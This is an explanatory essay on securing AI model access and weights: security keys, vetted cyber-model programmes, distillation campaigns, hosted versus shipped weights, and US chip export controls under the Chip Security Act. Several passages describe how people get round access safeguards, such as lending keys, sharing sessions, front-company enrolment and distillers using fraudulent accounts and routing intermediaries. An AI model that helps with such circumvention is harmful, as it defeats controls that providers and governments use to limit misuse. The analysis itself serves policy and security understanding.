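A security key is a device about the size of a door key that plugs into a computer or connects to a phone by short-range radio. Most follow FIDO2, which combines a web standard with a protocol for linking the key to the browser. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, the standards body W3C published the current version of the web standard on 25 August 2026.

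The user first registers the key:

1. The provider's website sends the browser a random number and the name of the site.
2. The user touches the security key, which creates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone.
3. The device keeps the private key and returns the public one. It can add an attestation of its make and model.

Each later login is a challenge-response exchange:

1. The site sends a fresh random challenge.
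2. The browser adds the web address of the page that is actually open.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that site. If it has one, it waits for the user's touch, and sometimes a PIN, then signs the challenge and the address together.
4. The site checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

The toy keys from the first section, with the private number 7 and the public numbers 3 and 33, show why the address matters. Suppose the real site's address is 1, a fake site's address is 5, and the device signs the sum of the address and the challenge. If the challenge is 4, the device signs 5 at the real site and returns 14. The site raises 14 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the sum it expects. At the fake site, the device signs 9 and returns 15. The criminal can forward the 15 to the real site, but the same check gives 9 instead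 of 5, so the login fails.

The device wouldn't sign anything for the fake site, because it has no private key for that address. W3C (2025) makes the browser and the device jointly responsible for this restriction. A password offers no such protection, because a user fooled by a fake page can type it in, and the criminal can use it at once.

This works because the user wants to keep criminals out of the account and has no reason to tamper with the browser. The buyer of the example system may want to defeat the dongle, and a security key does little against users like him:

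- **He can lend it.** The device responds to anyone who has it and knows its PIN. He can also log in himself and type in someone else's questions.
- **He can share a session, or lose one.** After a login, the site gives the browser a long random number that stands in for the key until the session ends. Anyone who copies that number can use the account from another computer. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes shorter sessions, which reduce the time a thief has.
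- **He can enrol under a false name.** Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* separates the identity check, which connects a real person to an account, from the security key, which protects that account afterwards. If a front company passes the first check, the key will protect the front company's account.

A provider can't use security keys to limit the number of accounts either. A security key creates different cryptographic keys for each account, and its attestation normally identifies the device's model but not the individual device. One person could therefore use the same security key for several accounts without the provider noticing.

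### Who can use the most capable models?

Companies train their models to refuse many requests that would help someone break into a computer. These refusals also obstruct people who test their own systems for weaknesses. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes that relaxed the restrictions for vetted users.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for tasks such as developing working attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

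Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to verify their identity, hold a paid plan and register at least one physical FIDO2 key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager is the same kind of login, but it doesn't count. OpenAI accepts only certified devices whose private key can't leave the device, and it checks their attestation during registration.

From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most capable cyber models to switch on stronger account security, but they could use software passkeys. In August, it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September. It later gave existing users until 1 October, according to its help pages.

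According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. The explicit hardware-key rule therefore applies to individuals with Blue access, while the models that complete almost every request go to organisations, which have separate security requirements.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels, asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and asks organisations for their registration details. It also requires phishing-resistant login, which a security key would provide, but doesn't specify a physical key.

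| Access | Who can apply | Main login and device requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Adults with a paid plan | A physical security key |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate security requirements, with approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations | Phishing-resistant login from 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant login and devices the organisation controls |
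| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |

Neither company's published requirements for these levels include a satellite receiver or a timed ping. OpenAI comes closest with GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts automated requests only from network addresses on an approved list. This restriction has the same weakness as Denning and MacDoran's shared rooftop antenna, because it locates the office and not the employee.

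Both companies also consider location when they decide whom to admit. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel the organisation to give access. These checks depend on paperwork and judgement, but they address what the customer might do with the answers, which a location device can't measure.

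When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It didn't have to recover anything from the users, because they had never received the weights. Some of those who lost access may have been legitimate researchers.

Hardware keys also make automation harder. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that customers can't fully automate their use of the service, which is a drawback for security teams whose software scans code overnight.

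### What can a rival learn from the answers?

An approved user can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The user sends the model thousands or millions of prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that this doesn't require the original model's code or weights. Companies often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

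Language models are easier to imitate this way than the image classifiers described earlier, which thieves copied poorly when they could see only a few answers. A classifier that chooses one of 100 labels reveals at most about 7 bits per answer. A 1,000-token reply can carry up to 17,000 bits, and may explain how the model solved the problem. For programming questions, the imitator can also run the code and discard answers that don't work.

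The result depends on the student model and on which questions the imitator asks. A model trained on a million answers about programming may write good code but answer medical questions poorly.

#### The reported campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach.

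*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives the figures for each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools and programming |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and coordinating tools |

A hospital whose staff asked the example system 1,000 questions a day would take five months to match DeepSeek's number of exchanges and about 36 years to match MiniMax's. A limit on the number of answers could therefore stop the largest campaign without affecting the hospital, but a limit low enough to stop the smallest would affect the hospital too.

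On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and had made distillation the core of their development strategy.

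The agencies also describe how the companies reached models that weren't available in China. The companies used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven China-based laboratories, according to Financial Express. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

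#### The dispute

China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones. The ministry accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations to suppress Chinese companies.

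The ministry is right that distillation is common. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But showing that distillation is common doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint, which is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

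The American evidence has weaknesses too. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's account records, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but not during the period the agencies give.

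Even accurate counts of exchanges wouldn't show how much the Chinese models gained. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

#### Stopping it

A provider that hosts its software can at least look for distillation. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large business. They also suggest that providers share information, because a campaign spread across several companies may look harmless to each of them.

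They also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected imitators receive, to make them less useful for training. This could harm an honest customer whom the provider suspects by mistake. For example, a security team checking thousands of files might look like an imitator, and wouldn't know that its answers had become less reliable.

Tom's Hardware describes a method that is harder to block, in which imitators buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The provider sees only customers asking normal questions, and those customers can sell the answers months later. Neither a security key nor a location check would help, because the customer may have been an authorized user in an approved location.

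### Hosting and shipping compared

The strongest version of shipping that is practical today uses encrypted weights and a protected processor on the customer's premises.

| | Hosted model | Model on a protected processor at the customer's site |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | The customer never receives them | Depends on the customer being unable to break the processor |
| Privacy of the customer's data | The provider can usually read the prompts | Prompts can stay on site |
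| Use without a connection | No | Yes, with a licence delivered by hand |
| Withdrawing access | The provider can refuse the next request | At the next check, or when the licence ends |
| Dependence on the provider | For every answer | For licences, updates and repairs |
| Detecting distillation | The provider can look for unusual use | Difficult if the site is isolated |

The provider's ability to detect misuse conflicts with the customer's privacy. To look for misuse, Anthropic requires users in its cyber programme to let it retain their data, unless they already have an exemption. OpenAI doesn't grant Daybreak users zero data retention by default. A company that asks a model to find weaknesses in its software may therefore leave a list of those weaknesses on the provider's servers.

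Some arrangements reduce this problem. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. A provider can also run a hosted model in a trusted execution environment, as Cohere does. Its staff then can't examine suspicious prompts, so any checks for misuse have to run automatically inside that environment.

Customers can also reach some restricted models through a cloud company they already use. OpenAI offers both levels of Daybreak within customers' existing Amazon cloud environments (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). This may simplify contracts and data handling, but customers still need a connection and don't receive the weights.

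Hosting also gives the provider, and its government, more power over the customer. In June 2026, the United States blocked foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. A foreign hospital that had switched to one of these models would have lost access at once. With a shipped model and a 30-day licence, the hospital would have had up to 30 days to find a replacement.

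Providers also retire models for ordinary reasons. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its automated service on 1 February 2027. Customers who have tested their procedures with that model will have to retest them with another. A model shipped to the customer could keep running unchanged for as long as its licence allowed.

#### Customers who can't use a hosted model

A hosted model can't be used where there is no reliable connection, such as on a submarine or in a remote mine. Some power stations and factories deliberately isolate their control systems from the internet, and connecting them to a hosted model would remove that protection. Even with a good connection, a distant server is too slow for a machine that must react within a few milliseconds.

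Other customers have an internet connection but face limits on where they can send their data. A government department may have to keep classified documents on its own network, and rules may forbid a hospital from sending patient records abroad. A data centre in the same country might satisfy the hospital's rules, but it wouldn't help the department unless it was also approved for classified documents.

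A foreign government might also refuse to depend on a service that another country can switch off. It may want a model it can use in emergencies, when a diplomatic dispute or a damaged cable could cut off the service.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have several of these reasons. But Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the model's abilities. A provider may therefore be especially reluctant to trust some of the customers with the strongest case for receiving the weights.

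## What do governments require, and who objects?

The United States has twice added a kind of AI software to its list of controlled exports, in 2020 and 2025. Both rules required exporters to get a licence, the government's permission for a particular sale, but neither required a dongle, an approved chip or a location check. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing location requirements for AI chips, and most of the arguments over them would also apply to a similar rule for software.

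### Controls on AI software itself

On 6 January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send one narrow kind of software to any country except Canada. The rule covered programs for analysing satellite images and similar data, but only if they did all of the following:

1. They let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, on the screen.
2. They adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
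3. They trained a neural network on the examples.
4. They used the network to find the same kind of object in other images.

A program that lacked even one of these features fell outside the rule, so a developer could remove the marking tool and export the rest. The control would also have lapsed after a year if BIS had not renewed it, as it first did in January 2021.

In January 2025, BIS created an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. If the provider of the example system trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, the total would be

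6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a sixteenth of the threshold, so the provider would not have needed a licence under 4E091. The entry also exempted weights that anyone could download and closed models less capable than the best downloadable one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

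American AI software is still subject to the general export rules, which forbid unlicensed sales to embargoed countries, sanctioned buyers and weapons programmes. The government can also act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked foreign users from two Anthropic models. A November 2026 rule restricts remote use of advanced chips. The export rules and the remote-access rule control who may buy or use the technology but don't require a token or location device in the software.

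An older provision comes closer to key release. Since September 2016, sending properly encrypted software abroad has not counted as an export, provided that it stays encrypted until it reaches the recipient and that nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or certain embargoed countries. Giving someone the key requires the same permission as giving them the software, if the sender knows that the key will let them read it. The provider of the example system could therefore probably send its encrypted file across a border without a licence, but might need one before the dongle released the key. The provision doesn't specify what kind of device must protect the key.

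### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to be able to check whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

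#### What would count as a check?

The original bill required every covered chip to have a mechanism that verified its location. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July of that year, replaced this with a choice of methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or its subsidiary, that controls the chips and can account for all of them;
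- ping-based location verification;
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds convincing.

The committee's version kept this approach. An exporter might therefore comply without changing its chips, because the department could accept an inspection or a company's own inventory instead of a ping. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department would choose the method.

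#### When would exporters have to report?

The 2025 bill required an exporter to tell the government if it obtained "credible information" that a chip had moved, reached the wrong user or been tampered with. The exporter did not have to report a chip merely because it stopped responding.

Under the committee's version, exporters would have to file a report if a security mechanism could not confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, once they had had a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. This would cover chips that stop responding, so a smuggler could no longer avoid a report just by disconnecting a chip.

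Huizenga weakened this duty in a version he offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) says only that the department's final rule "may include" such reports.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each exported chip needs | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion | The same, following the department's recommendations |
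| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What exporters must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Whatever the department decides |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Required within two years of the study | Optional | Optional |

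Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, thinks the committee's deadlines are far too long. In the worst case, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law took effect. She also objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on inspections. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so she wants random visits or very short notice. Rehman thinks the bill should require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, rather than just allow it.

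#### What the June version leaves out

Huizenga's amendment excludes chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming cards would be exempt. Five gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each have 160 gigabytes in total, enough to hold the example system's 140-gigabyte model. Someone who stole the model's weights could therefore run them on exempt hardware.

Under another clause, the amendment may not be read as directing the department to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. The department would therefore have no instruction to require a satellite receiver, a sealed case or a better clock. A ping would have to rely on the keys already in the chip, including any that an owner can extract.

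#### Its place in the defence bill

Supporters attached the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate could not agree to start debate.

By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on technology exports to China. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

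Scrutiny of Nvidia increased support for the bills that month. Much of that scrutiny concerned Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under criminal investigation in the United States for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed said it complied with export law and would cooperate with the authorities, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

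On 4 December 2026, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, had approved including all three bills in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law.

If the president signed a law with Huizenga's timetable at the end of December, the department would have to report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and make them final by the end of the year.

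### How strong is the evidence of smuggling?

Transformer cites reports that vendors in a Shenzhen market openly sold export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips, and that a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months of 2025. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a typical smuggler uses a shell company to import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. The chips are then relabeled and shipped to China, and the shell company disappears.

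Court cases provide more detail, although they often involve unproven accusations. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 each, roughly the price of an eight-GPU server, so the 600 items were probably whole servers.

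In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. According to Infobae, the company said in October 2026 that the diversion uncovered by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. But the amount that investigators find depends on how hard they look. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips mentioned earlier is much larger than the court cases alone would suggest, and nobody can check it directly.

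#### Trackers in the boxes

American investigators have already used location devices to find smuggled chips. In August 2025, Reuters reported that they had secretly put trackers in selected shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, they put smartphone-sized trackers on the boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

A tracker has its own battery and transmitter, so it can report from a warehouse or lorry, where a chip is switched off and can't answer a ping. But investigators have to know which shipment to watch, and smugglers who suspect a tracker can look for it. In a criminal case that month, prosecutors quoted a message telling someone to check servers carefully for trackers. A chip's signing key is harder to remove because it is part of the processor the smuggler wants to sell.

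#### Fake servers and hair dryers

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026, described earlier, shows how inspections might fail. The three accused men, including a co-founder of the company, allegedly showed inspectors non-working servers. The Washington Examiner reports that they allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels, which they then attached to other machines.

If the allegations are true, a check that relied on serial-number labels would have counted the non-working servers as real ones, because a label doesn't prove which server it is attached to. The committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after the indictment, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the case. Yet the bill allows inspections and inventories, among other methods, instead of an electronic check.

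Better checks would also produce more reports for officials to investigate. Suppose companies exported 500,000 covered chips a year and 0.45% of them, the rate at the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, stopped responding because of ordinary faults. Honest customers alone would generate 2,250 reports a year, or about nine every working day.

In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects that BIS would need ten more employees to write rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. These duties might leave them little time to follow up on silent chips.

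### What do the critics object to?

The bill's supporters see location checks as a way to make existing export controls work. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that Chinese companies have repeatedly used smuggled American chips for their AI models, and that the bill would make this harder. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips to carry a tag identifying their destination country, according to Eastland. Chipmakers, foreign governments and some buyers have raised several objections.

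#### New security holes

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building a secret entrance or an off switch into a chip would give hackers something to exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators obtain the keys. Within about a year, the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could keep the encryption and defeat the investigators' access, because only a 16-bit code protected the data investigators needed. The code had only 65,536 possible values, the same number as a dongle's 16-bit challenge.

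A location ping requires much less than the Clipper chip did, because no outsider needs a key to the customer's data. Transformer similarly points out that the bill as a whole requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

New firmware can contain bugs, and a database showing where a country keeps its AI chips would interest spies. Huizenga's amendment would require the department to study whether stronger mechanisms create new vulnerabilities. Under the amendment, the law also could not be read as directing the department to require anything that "meaningfully" undermines a chip's security. The July 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording gives the department more room to accept small risks.

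#### Surveillance

A ping can show which region a chip is in, but usually not which building. According to Transformer, it also wouldn't expose the data the chip processes.

The department could also record the location and user of every exported chip, and require anyone involved in selling, shipping or guarding it to supply that information. A foreign company might therefore escape close electronic tracking but still be listed in an American register.

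Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also collects more than a location. It uses a program on the customer's servers that reads operating data and sends it to a cloud service Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program can't change the data it reads, and its source code is public, so customers can check what it does on their servers. They have less control over what happens to the data once Nvidia has it. Huizenga's amendment would require the department to explain how its rules would apply in countries that restrict the transfer of such data.

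#### Remote shutdown

A chip that can report its location might later get an update that stops it from working in the wrong place. The original bill required the department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Lawmakers removed that study from the July 2025 draft and added the clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch.

That clause gives buyers less protection than it may appear to. It limits what the new law directs the department to require, but it doesn't forbid chipmakers from building an off switch. Huizenga's amendment also leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged.

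Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under that bill, advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This resembles the expiring licences that Petrie proposed. Critics who see location checks as a first step towards remote control can therefore point to the plans of one of the current bill's sponsors, although Congress would have to pass the stricter bill separately.

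#### Cost and lost sales

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology lobby group TechNet called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a technical review before Congress legislated. Transformer reported that they warned the bill could cost too much and still fail to achieve its goals.

The Congressional Budget Office puts the government's extra spending at $12 million over 2026–2031. It also expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost them less than $214 million a year. That estimate covers only companies that don't need an export licence, which would have to give the department information on request. It leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms, which companies that do need a licence would pay for, because by law the office doesn't count the conditions of a licence as a mandate.

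The running costs would probably be small for a company of Nvidia's size. Eastland reports that Nvidia's revenue in the Chinese region was $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, or about $26 million a day, even though it sold only less advanced chips there. The highest estimate given earlier for running landmark servers for a year, $12.5 million, is less than half a day of that revenue.

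Losing customers would cost far more. A buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia who distrusts American tracking might choose a Chinese supplier, and the United States would lose both the sale and its influence over the chips. Supporters expect sales to grow instead, because the government might allow exports to countries it now considers too risky if chips can reliably show where they are. Huizenga's amendment calls for the department to recommend such changes but doesn't guarantee them.

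It also lets the department waive the requirements if competition from foreign chips makes them an undue burden, other export powers can't solve the problem, and the waiver serves national security. The department must send Congress a detailed analysis 30 days beforehand. An exporter losing sales would therefore have to wait until the damage was large enough to measure.

#### Untested technology

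In March 2026, the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America.

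Foster's story would fit what is known about the chips. Some critics said the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major chip redesigns take two or three years. But Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that an update might take as little as six months.

A check that works with honest owners may still fail against owners who cheat, and Nvidia's representatives may have been talking only about honest owners. Researchers have timed rented GPUs successfully, but nobody has shown that a national system would work against thousands of owners with a financial reason to deceive it, so the SIA's word "untested" is fair in that respect. An industry that doubts the technology could help settle the question by testing it. Foster said he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

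On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia announced that it would make its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. AI cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips must use it to verify the chips' location and identity for BIS audits, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The tool is free, and Nvidia says it wants to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

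The announcement makes it hard to argue that no location check is feasible, but it gives little evidence of how well this one would catch smugglers. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia did not give a starting date or explain how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

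The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it can cryptographically verify a chip's identity only on Nvidia's two newest generations. Those exclude the H100 and H200, so for these chips the tool relies on data from a computer that the owner controls. A smuggler's customer can also leave the software off, and Nvidia would then have to notice that the chips were missing.

### Why would a foreign buyer trust the lock?

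On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. In the following weeks, the press reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20.

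The Chip Security Act was still a proposal at the time, and the H20s were legal exports to China, so there was no diversion for a location check to detect. But China couldn't easily verify Nvidia's denial. Much of a GPU's firmware is secret, and its maker can change it with a signed update. Even a buyer who inspects a chip has to trust the company that signs later updates and the government that has authority over that company.

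China had a political reason to raise such doubts, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Other buyers have seen American suppliers withdraw services. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. The case shows how a buyer could lose a service over a decision by a government with no direct role in the sale.

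Buyers who want to avoid this risk need another supplier. In 2025, Transformer described Huawei as still far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. The historian Chris Miller said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make, although it was reportedly trying to triple its AI chip production. Buyers who need the fastest chips may therefore have to accept tracking, but a hospital running one 70-billion-parameter model doesn't need them.

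#### Who should hold the keys?

If one company holds the only key to a foreign hospital's AI model, that company can stop the model from running, and the company's government may be able to order it to do so. The hospital could ask for a copy of the key, but with a copy it could decrypt the weights at any time.

The two sides could instead split the key so that no single party has it. Suppose the key is the number 7, and a trusted device draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The provider receives the point (1, 11), the hospital's government receives (2, 15), and a neutral organisation receives (3, 19). Anyone with two points can draw the line and find that it crosses x = 0 at 7. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross x = 0 at any number. Real systems use the same idea with much larger numbers.

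With this arrangement, the provider can't cut the hospital off by itself, because the other two parties can recover the key without it. That also means they can decrypt the weights without its consent. Requiring the provider's share every time would make the weights safer, but it would once again let the provider stop the model. Splitting the key doesn't remove this conflict, because any provider that can stop a dishonest customer can also cut off an honest one.

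A sealed processor could combine the shares internally, so that none of the parties saw the complete key. The hospital's government would then have to trust the processor's maker. If the maker is American, this would raise the same dispute over trust as the H20 did.

Location checks create a similar dispute over who runs the landmark servers. A country might let an American company measure how quickly its chips reply, but refuse to let an American agency decide when a slow reply counts as a violation. The country could run its own landmark servers, but the United States would then have to trust it to be honest. Machine-tool makers that fit relocation detectors face the same problem, because they decide when to unlock a customer's machine.

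### Models that anyone can download

None of these locks applies to a model whose developer publishes the weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 70B in April 2024, and DeepSeek published those of R1 in January 2025. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the models without a key. A hospital that finds a free model good enough has little reason to accept a locked one that might stop working.

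The American export control 4E091 exempted published model weights and closed models less capable than the best published one. As published models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. That makes sense for export control, since restricting an ability that everyone can download has little security value. But it also means that a developer in another country could weaken the control by publishing a strong model, and an American developer could escape it in the same way.

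A lock can help a government keep a dangerous ability from spreading only until a free model has the same ability. If one appears after a year, a lock that would hold for four years serves that purpose for only one. The provider may benefit for longer, because a customer who has built its procedures around the provider's model won't necessarily switch as soon as a free one matches it.

Chip controls are different because even a free model needs chips to run on. A country with few advanced chips can download the best published weights and still be unable to serve millions of users or train a successor. This is the main reason the Chip Security Act isn't pointless even though free models have no lock.

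But chip controls do little to prevent small-scale use. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. It then fits on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards, which Huizenga's amendment would not cover.
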